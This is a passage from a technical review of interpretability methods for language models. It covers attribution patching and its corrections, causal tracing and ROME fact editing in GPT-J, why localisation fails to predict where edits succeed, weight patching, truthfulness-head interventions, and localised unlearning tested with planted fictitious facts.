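Edin and colleagues first checked that the problem occurs in real models. They chose cases where several positions contributed substantially, then removed the two largest attention scores separately and together. They measured the change at the attention layer itself so that later layers couldn't compensate. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing both scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

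They then tested GIM's rankings on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as the top-ranked items are removed cumulatively, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same average when removal starts from the bottom of the list, so lower is better. For rankings of input tokens in LLaMA-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, the results were:

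| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient × input difference | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| AttnLRP, an earlier modified gradient | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.26 |

GIM performed best in most of the comparisons across models and datasets, often only narrowly ahead of AttnLRP. For internal sites in the same 1B model, GIM did best in the early layers. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, was slightly better in the middle and late layers.

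These tests remove many items together, which suits a method designed for redundancy. They don't show that the softmax change caused the improvement. Fixing the normalisation and halving the gradients already improved results substantially. Adding the temperature improved them further for most models but sometimes made them worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature may help for reasons unrelated to shared attention.

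They also argue that when either of two causes would have been enough, as with the two rocks and the bottle, both deserve credit, but that a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed deserves none for the original output. On this view, a good ranking would include both positions in the example but leave out a dormant backup head. That is reasonable for explaining what produced this output, but a researcher who wants to switch the behaviour off also needs to know about the backup.

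### Paths that nearly cancel

A component can raise the metric along one path and lower it along another. Suppose its direct effect is +1.00 and its effect through a later layer is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the second effect by about 5 per cent, an error that would hardly matter for either path alone, the estimated total becomes 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 and the component drops to the bottom of the ranking.

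Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, the second of the two corrections that turn attribution patching into AtP*. It works as follows:

1. Choose one layer and block the gradient from passing through what that layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Recompute the estimate for every site.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
4. Add up the absolute values of a site's estimates and divide by L − 1.

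The method divides by L − 1 because blocking the site's own layer always gives zero. In a network of 11 layers, blocking the layer that carries the negative path gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking any other layer gives 0. The final score is 1.00/10 = 0.10, which is enough to put the component back among the candidates.

On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop raised the estimates for three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a clear sign of cancellation, whereas the median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop needs up to L backward passes, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because near-perfect cancellation tends to depend on the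 prompt.

Averaging can also cancel effects, if a site helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. A site that responds only to one name will still have a low average.

GradDrop gives the component a score of 0.10, which is higher than its true total effect of 0.05. Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop may partly offset compensation by later layers, since one of its terms leaves out the compensating layer. But they use AtP* only to decide which sites to measure first by exact patching, and exact patching gives this component an effect of 0.05.

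### A bound on missed sites

Exact patching of the top candidates removes false positives but can't reveal sites that the estimates missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of sites, including each site with probability p. They estimate a site's effect by subtracting the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. A statistical test then gives the smallest upper bound, at a confidence level such as 99 per cent, on the effect of any site outside the top 1,024. In one of their two demonstrations, the estimates had missed a site with a sizeable effect, and the procedure found it fairly early.

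This method relies on effects being roughly additive. If sites interact in pairs, the estimate for a site is its own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions. For max(A, B), where noising A alone does nothing and the interaction is 1, the estimate for A is p. A therefore looks negligible when p is 0.01, whereas setting p to 0.5 would give A its Shapley value of 0.5. A small p shrinks the interaction terms, which makes the estimates of single-site effects accurate but also hides the redundancy. A researcher can use the bound to check that no unlisted site has a large effect alone, but both halves of a redundant pair would pass that check.

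### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask when a gradient estimate can be trusted. They write the exact effect as

exact effect = gradient estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, taken through the rest of the network. The middle term measures how far the response bends away from a straight line. One extra backward pass computes this term without building the full matrix. Dividing its size by the size of the gradient estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

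In the saturated example the score is about 4, which is a clear warning. But adding the term raises the estimate only from 0.020 to 0.098, because the curvature at the starting point reveals little about the steep section further along. Splitting the change into K equal steps and correcting each one should reduce the remaining error roughly in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the estimate is 0.92, compared with the exact value of 0.878.

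They attribute most of the error to the network downstream rather than to the non-linearity at the patched site. Curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Their own results for neurons suggest the opposite. Exact patching has the same effect just before a neuron's activation function as just after it, so any difference in error between the two positions must come from that function. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2 per cent before the function and 4.3 per cent after it. The second-order term reduced the error before the function to 11.7 per cent, which is still higher than the error after it. Their explanation is more convincing for the outputs of attention heads.

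The main tests covered 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the one with John and Mary, choosing a later year, and recalling facts. The corrupted prompts swapped the names in the first task and replaced one token with a random one in the other two. The error below is the average for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

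| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works very well in the first two rows. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation was too large for a single step, which overshot and doubled the error. On facts, most of the error remained even with five steps. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but it also stayed at 40.57 per cent on Gemma-2-2B with ten points. Either the response is too irregular for so few points, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the exact effects.

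Smaller errors changed the rankings mainly near the cut-off. On the John and Mary task, the one-step correction barely changed the rank correlation with exact patching over all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which was 0.568 before and 0.567 after. But it moved head 4.11 from 27th place to 12th by raising its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404. The head's exact effect is 0.765, which ranks seventh. On the task of choosing a later year, the five-step version raised the share of the true top five heads recovered in GPT-2 small from 70.1 to 83.2 per cent.

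Zhang and Wang also scored GIM against exact patching, and it was significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. In a smaller comparison over all heads of Pythia-410M, GIM was better, with an error of 2.6 per cent against the plain gradient's 4.4. Neither result shows whether GIM achieves its own aim. In the example with two equal positions, exact patching assigns each an effect of only 0.009, so a method that credits both must disagree with it.

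More accurate single-site estimates can lead to better circuits even if the second kind of error remains. On a public benchmark that keeps the top-ranked connections and ablates the rest, the five-step version beat two standard gradient methods on both measures in five of six settings.

Even a perfect estimate of head 4.11's noising effect would not reveal that it ranked only 62nd by denoising in the earlier comparison by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. For two sites A and B, the second-order approximation of the joint effect also contains an interaction term, δ_AᵀH_ABδ_B, which the correction for single sites omits. Zhang and Wang point out that the computation needed to measure these interactions grows with the square of the number of sites.

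## Facts in GPT-J: where a signal can be read and where an edit works

Even an exact single-site ranking may not show where to intervene to change what the model does. The clearest evidence comes from factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of denoising to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, then rewrote single facts by editing one layer in that region. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared denoising and editing results fact by fact, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The denoising result for a fact was almost useless for predicting where an edit would succeed.

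### Causal tracing

The denoising method is causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle", it works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation at a chosen layer and token, and note the probability of "Seattle".

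Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings and repeated each test with ten noise samples. Across 1,000 facts, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the noisy one. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Effects were also large at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to make its prediction there. Judging by Zhang and Nanda's comparison, swapping the subject for a similar one would probably have given smaller effects than noise did.

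### What a window of layers conceals

Restoring the residual stream at a token brings back everything that earlier layers wrote there. To find which layers wrote it, Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP layer at a time, but the effects were generally negligible. They took this as a sign that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring MLP outputs together and plotted the result at the middle of the window. Restoring the best window for each fact raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6 per cent on average, close to its clean value. At the subject's last token, the peak effect was 6.6 percentage points for MLP windows and 1.6 for attention windows. Hase and colleagues mostly used windows of five layers.

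A window's score measures the combined effect of its layers, so the plot can't show how much each layer contributes. Suppose MLP layer 15 alone supplies a fact. Every ten-layer window that includes it scores 1, so the plot shows a plateau ten layers wide. Now suppose layers 10 to 19 each supply a tenth of the fact. The window covering exactly those layers scores 1 and the windows one layer earlier or later score 0.9, so the plot peaks at layer 14, although layer 14 supplies no more than layer 10. If neighbouring layers have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as Zhang and Nanda found, the peak is even sharper.

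Windows also distort the ends of the plot. With a window of ten, the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layers 1 to 4 whatever the layers contain. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

### A signal on its way through the model

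A high tracing score can also mark a place that a signal merely passes through. Suppose that in an invented model, attention in layer 2 brings the full name "Space Needle" together at the token "Needle". The MLP in layer 5 responds to the full name by adding "Seattle" to the residual stream there. No later layer reads or changes that signal until layer 20, where a head copies it to the end of the prompt.

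| What the researcher restores | Recovery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at "Needle" after layer 1 | none | the full name is not there yet |
| Stream at "Needle" after layers 2 to 4 | full | layer 5 can now look up the fact |
| Stream at "Needle" after layers 5 to 19 | full | the fact is already there |
| Stream at "Needle" after layer 20 or later | none | the head has already read the noisy stream |
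| Output of the layer 5 MLP only | full | it contains the fact |
| Output of the layer 12 MLP only | none | it contributes nothing |

Restoring the stream gives a perfect score at 18 layers, though only one of them has the fact in its weights.

Meng and colleagues ran another test that separates the second row from the third. They restored the stream at one layer but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. In the invented model, restoring the stream after layers 2 to 4 would now fail, because layer 5 could no longer look anything up, while restoring it after layer 5 would still work. Similarly, in GPT-2 XL, restoring the stream at the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring it at higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. This is good evidence that MLP layers in the middle of the model do something necessary for recall,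 though the test identifies a range of layers rather than a single layer.

Restoring a component's output instead of the stream is safer but can still credit the wrong component. Suppose layer 5 writes "Seattle" to the stream, and the MLP in layer 12 reads it and writes it again more strongly. Restoring that MLP's clean output alone may recover the answer because the output contains "Seattle", even though the MLP would amplify any city in the same way.

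The signal may also move between tokens. Suppose a head in layer 8 copies "Seattle" from "Needle" to the next token, "is", and the head in layer 20 can read it from either token. Restoring the stream at either token after layer 8 recovers the answer, so the map shows two strong sites for one stored fact. Noising only one of these sites in a clean run doesn't change the answer, as in the max(A, B) case.

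Restoring the stream at "Needle" scores equally well after layers 5 and 12, but an edit that works at layer 5 could fail at layer 12. Changing what layer 5 writes changes both copies of "Seattle", while changing what layer 12 writes at "Needle" leaves the copy at "is" intact.

Real traces also show information about a fact moving between tokens. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, Meng and colleagues found that the decisive lookup happened at "Windows", not at the last word of the name. The information seemed to pass through attention at "Media".

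### From tracing to ROME

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a single fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP layer.

An MLP layer first turns its input into a pattern of neuron activations and then multiplies that pattern by a matrix W to get its output. ROME treats the pattern as a key, k, and the output as the value stored under it, so that Wk = v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method has three steps:

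1. Find the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the activations at its last token over a set of random preceding texts.
2. Search for an output v\* which, if the layer produced it at that token, would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's description of what the Space Needle is close to the original.
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

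The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C, estimated from Wikipedia, measures how keys vary across ordinary text. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix. If k\* is (1, 0), a key of (0, 1) then gives the same output as before the edit, while a key of (0.6, 0.8) gets 60 per cent of the change intended for the Space Needle. The edit can therefore change outputs for similar subjects unintentionally, so a good test has to include them.

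On 7,500 test records from CounterFact, a collection of false facts compiled to test such edits, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in GPT-2 XL for 100.0 per cent of edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the right answer was still more likely in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

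Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around the 18th layer, near the middle of the region that tracing had highlighted. They took this agreement as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

Tracing and editing results can agree on average even when they don't agree for individual facts. Suppose tracing peaks at layer 4 for most facts and at layer 18 for the rest, while an edit at layer 6 works for all of them. The average trace correctly suggests editing an early layer, but knowing where tracing peaks for a particular fact doesn't help choose the layer to edit.

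Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two for 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They ran ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, where layer 6 is the default for GPT-J, chosen from averaged traces. For each fact and layer they computed two numbers:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (clean probability − noisy probability)

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before).

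The first measure concerns the right answer, and the second concerns the false one. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run, 0.001 in the noisy run and 0.5 after restoring some MLP layers, the tracing effect is about 0.54. The tracing covered only MLP outputs and took the highest effect at any token.

For many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits still worked in layers 4 to 9, where editing methods are normally applied to this model. At layer 6, facts with a higher tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. This is better read as no relationship, since the correlation was near zero at most other layers and was −0.006 at layer 6 with the measures that Meng and colleagues had used.

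They then asked how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain, on a scale (R²) where 1 means all of it:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The figure of 0.947 for the choice of layer mostly reflects the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer, which nobody would choose to edit. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested, so almost all the variation must come from layer 28. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report also imply that edits there nearly always failed. They would fail because ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and after the final layer no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

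Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, so the same ceiling limits how much tracing could have predicted. A fairer test needs a measure that varies more. For ROME's success on paraphrases, the choice of layer alone had an R² of 0.279, the tracing effect alone 0.001, and the two together 0.303. For single-layer fine-tuning, the corresponding values on the original prompt were 0.756, 0.062 and 0.758. Tracing predicted little in either case, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain the main result.

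Another possible explanation for tracing's poor predictions is that most facts are spread so widely that any layer holds part of them. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and the tracing effect still explained only 2 per cent of the variation in edit success. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for another set of facts, for windows of ten layers, and for traces taken only at the subject's last token. Setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them gave no better predictions.

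### Four altered editing tasks

Replacing a fact might be the wrong test, because knowing where a fact is stored could matter more for erasing it. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the task, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the right answer is "Spain", and the standard edit, Error Injection, replaces it with "Sweden".

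The R² values below are for fine-tuning five neighbouring layers, which matches the five layers restored in each trace:

| Task | Subject | Aim of the edit | Tracing effect | Choice of layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | normal | raise "Sweden" | 0.055 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | normal | raise the model's answer under noise | 0.045 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | normal | lower "Spain" | 0.025 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
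| Fact Amplification | normal | raise "Spain" | 0.010 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | noisy | raise "Spain" | 0.100 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

The Fact Erasure row is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where tracing located a fact hardly helped even when the only aim was to remove that fact.

Fact Forcing partly restored the link. It differs from Fact Amplification only in the noise added to the subject, so the noise must be responsible. This makes sense because the edit now does much the same thing as the restoration in a trace, producing the right answer when the subject is corrupted. The improvement was still small. Tracing added 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer, the largest gain for any method and task. For Fact Forcing with ROME, adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.422 to 0.425.

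Matching the number of layers didn't help either. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, aligned edits with traces no better than ROME did, and fine-tuning five layers was no better than fine-tuning one.

### Why edits work where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what earlier and later layers contribute. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and only some of them happen to. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If they were right, edits should succeed at many layers wherever the original fact is stored, so Hase and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against using traces to choose a layer than against the original theory of recall.

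The weak point in this explanation is that a layer normally depends on receiving the right input from the layers before it. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, by Zhao and colleagues, as showing that a transformer's layers can change places with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that rearranging layers arbitrarily does great damage. They leave the question open.

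The way ROME chooses its new output may partly explain this. Step 2 searches for any vector that makes the rest of the network answer "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows only that later layers respond to some vector at that place, not that the layer used to supply "Seattle". ROME succeeded even at layer 25 of GPT-J, so a strong enough vector must usually be able to reach the end of the prompt through the last three layers, whether or not the model normally recalls facts that late.

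Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an intervention can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They studied patches that change an activation along a single direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Seattle and −1 for Paris, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. A researcher patches along the diagonal, giving the Paris run the Seattle run's value in that direction. This moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, even though it was 0 in both original runs.

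Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant parallel pathway. They link it to rank-one edits such as ROME and suggest that it could explain the mismatch between tracing and editing, because it would let an edit work in a layer that normally plays no role in recalling the fact.

The main defence of causal tracing is that it is meant to show where activations carry information about a fact, which is a separate question from where changing the weights will alter the output. Hase and colleagues make this point themselves and still consider tracing a reasonable way to study recall. They credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

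But if the questions are different, as this defence holds, a successful edit can't confirm a claim about where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues and many others had used successful edits for that purpose. An edit at the suggested layer needs to be compared with the same edit at other layers, and in GPT-J most of those edits would have worked too.

### Looking for the origin of a signal

Neither tracing nor editing shows whether a component originates a signal or passes it on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Weight Patching* by copying weights instead of activations. They give the same prompt to two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version further trained to follow instructions. They then replace one component's weights in the base model with those from the trained version and measure how much of the difference between the two models this removes.

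Suppose training taught an early neuron to detect the instruction to reply in capital letters, while a later head that passes this signal on stayed the same:

| Component | Copy its activation into the base model | Copy its weights into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Early neuron, changed by training | signal restored | signal restored |
| Later head, unchanged | signal restored | no effect |

The head's activation already contains the signal. Its weights don't, and in the base model it has nothing to pass on.

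To measure the signal, Sun and colleagues first compute an instruction direction, the average difference in the trained model's residual stream between prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it. F is the similarity between a model's residual stream and that direction at a chosen layer and token. A component's score is

(F of the patched base model − F of the base model) / (F of the trained model − F of the base model).

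The experiments covered six kinds of instruction, mainly in three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On the task of replying in capital letters, activation patching tended to rank attention heads in the middle layers highly, while weight patching tended to rank neurons in early layers highly, with little overlap between the two lists.

Further tests fit the idea that the neurons produce the signal and the heads carry it. Ablating a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little, while restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching. On average, 34 to 37 per cent of those neurons were also on the weight-patching list, depending on the model.

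Weight patching still ranks sites one at a time, so like denoising it can miss components that only work together. Something like this seems to happen in practice, since ablating a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. For attention heads, the method copies only the query and output weights, because several heads share the key and value weights in many recent models. It could therefore overlook a head that training changed in some other way.

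The method is also slow, taking about 1.77 million seconds of computing time, or 20 days, to patch every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49 per cent of its top 1,000 neurons matched the exact list, compared with 80 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model.

Nobody has yet used weight patching to determine where GPT-J stores facts. The method needs a second model that differs in the ability under study, and there is no obvious second model for a fact learned during original training. "Origin" here means only the weights that account for the difference between the two models, and those weights may depend on others that both models share.

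### Choosing layers to edit since then

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects the run of neighbouring MLP layers with the largest combined tracing effect in each model. It also found that Qwen3's peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a layer chosen for a base model may not suit its tuned version.

The choice of layer can depend on the wording too. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. Two phrasings about the Space Needle also differed, by four layers. These are a few examples and not a systematic test. An edit should hold for every phrasing, so a single prompt is a poor basis for choosing its layer.

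Different forms of the same knowledge may also produce different traces. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J. Effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances. The method therefore edits separate groups of layers for these forms. This is a sensible use of tracing if dividing the layers this way works better than other divisions, but we can't tell that from the traces alone.

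*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared average tracing scores with editing success in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and how well they matched depended on the model. In LLaDA, the two measures rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing scores had already fallen. A gradient method and an ablation method both agreed with tracing in Dream, so a faulty trace is an unlikely explanation. LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' result, since it compares averages across layers, not individual facts.

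*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a mild success for tracing in Gemma 3. Editing the layers selected by tracing worked on 95.2 per cent of the target facts, compared with 94.8 per cent for the last three layers, and scored better on three of the four other measures. But the last layers are a weak comparison, so the result shows that tracing can help avoid a bad choice, not that it finds a better layer than a fixed one in the early or middle part of the model.

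*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers using the gradients of the old and new facts instead of tracing. A more direct approach is to try the edit in several places. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to propose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also applied MEMIT to the same 1,000 facts in eight candidate bands of layers and compared the results.

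## Truthful answers and planted facts: comparing ranked sites with other sites

Edits to facts in GPT-J worked in nearly every layer, so a successful edit did not show where a fact was stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness, even though the evidence for the chosen sites had looked very strong.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

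They replicated inference-time intervention, a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues devised to make a model's answers more truthful. The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people might get wrong because of common misconceptions. The method has two stages:

1. Give the model questions with truthful or false answers and record each head's output at the last token. For each head, train a probe (here a logistic regression classifier) to tell the truthful answers from the false ones. Choose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
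2. For each chosen head, compute the average output for truthful answers minus the average for false ones. Add a multiple of this difference to the head's output while the model writes its answer.

This ranking comes from probes, not ablation. An accurate probe shows that a head's output contains information about truthfulness, but not that the model uses it, so the experiment doesn't directly test causal rankings. But Li and colleagues supported their choice of heads the same way Meng and colleagues had supported causal tracing, by showing that edits at the chosen sites worked.

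Wang and Veitch scored the edited model by multiplying its truthfulness by its informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by declining to answer. They edited the chosen heads and 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. Editing the chosen heads gave far better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

This control is weaker than it looks because the selection and the edit both depend on the same activations. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the head's outputs for truthful and false answers overlap, and the difference between their averages may be mostly noise. An edit based on that difference could then fail even if a better edit at that head would have worked.

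### The best edit at each site

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit instead of computing it from averages. The training objective raised the probability of a truthful answer relative to a false answer to the same question, up to a limit. The edit adds this vector to the residual stream at each layer:

added vector = (a · o) × Σ W_h b_h.

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream. Training learns b_h, the change to head h's output, and a, which makes the strength of the edit depend on o. Setting b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set confines the edit to that set.

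The trained edit gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness with all heads available, and it did about as well with only the 16 chosen heads. But it often did just as well with 16 random heads, using the same random sets that had seemed useless under the original recipe.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour. One experiment tested this by training edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five worked as well as training at all heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

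Each single-head edit writes through only one head, but a in the formula can read all 32 heads in the layer. This weakens the claim that one head is enough. It doesn't help the case for the chosen heads, because their edits could also read all 32. A stricter test would let each edit read only the head it changes.

Editing any of at least five unrelated heads makes the model truthful, so the effect of editing one does not show that truthfulness is located there. As with ROME, a successful edit shows only that later layers respond to the right vector. This evidence would not justify monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads, since a change elsewhere could alter its answers.

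The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not on the text it generates. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", though they don't consider the result rigorous evidence.

### Unlearning from a known place

Nobody knows where Alpaca-7B represents truthfulness, if it does so in any one place, so the probes may have picked the wrong heads. Researchers can avoid this doubt by planting knowledge in parameters they choose and then trying to remove it. Unlearning is further training that removes particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Localised unlearning updates only the parameters that seem to store the knowledge, in the hope of doing less damage elsewhere.

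In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make models forget a tenth of TOFU, a standard unlearning dataset of questions and answers about fictitious authors, while retaining the rest. They updated value vectors, the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the layer's output in proportion to their activation. They compared updating the top 10 per cent of value vectors, as ranked by each of three existing methods, with updating a random 10 per cent. The random selection gave the best trade-off between forgetting and retention in both models tested. In follow-up tests, one of the ranking methods sometimes did slightly better than random selection on one measure but worse on the other.

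The ranking methods may have missed the right vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the data to be retained.
2. Choose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and teach the model the data to be forgotten by updating only those vectors.
3. Unlearn that data by updating the same 10 per cent, or a different random 10 per cent that had no part in learning it.

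The table shows the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better. WGA lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, NPO treats them as rejected answers, DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know", and RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the data.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B, planted region | Llama 3.1 8B, other region | OLMo 2 7B, planted region | OLMo 2 7B, other region |
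|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing exactly where the facts were seems to have made almost no difference. The largest gap between regions is 0.007, smaller than the spread between random seeds in every cell. A second measure compared forgetting at the point where general performance had dropped to 95 per cent of its starting value. Across both measures, the planted region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, and no p-value was below 0.3.

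A toy layer shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on a prompt about a planted fact is 1 × v₁ + 0.5 × v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are single numbers standing in for value vectors. Planting the fact raised v₁ by 2. Lowering v₁ by 2 removes the fact, but lowering v₂ by 4 cancels its effect on this output just as well. However, lowering v₂ also does damage on prompts that activate v₂ and not v₁. Training can adjust thousands of value vectors, so it can probably keep such damage small.

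Lee and colleagues found something similar when they trained each layer's MLP output to match its output before the model learned the unwanted data. Updating the other region reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the planted one.

If an edit only cancels v₁ by changing v₂, the planted change is still in the weights, and later training might expose it again. The trade-off curves wouldn't reveal this, because they measure the model right after unlearning. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it is also unclear how far the result applies to knowledge a model learned with all its parameters free to change.

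### LACUNA: fixing the location before training

Testing whether methods target the right parameters requires an independent record of where the knowledge is. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) obtains this record by fixing the knowledge's location before the model sees the data. Using one localisation method's output as the record would be circular, since other methods would then score well just by agreeing with it.

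They took 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an email address and a phone number, and divided them into six groups. Each group received its own random 5 per cent of the model's weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. They then continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Whenever a passage concerned someone in a group, they set the gradient to zero for every weight outside that group's 5 per cent. Ordinary text updated all the weights. When each group had only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, the models could not memorise the details reliably.

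Three groups supply the details to forget, and three supply the details to retain. An earlier benchmark by Chang and colleagues also planted text in chosen neurons but did not use it to test unlearning. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), removing neurons that localisation methods found in Chang and colleagues' work often affected other memorised text.

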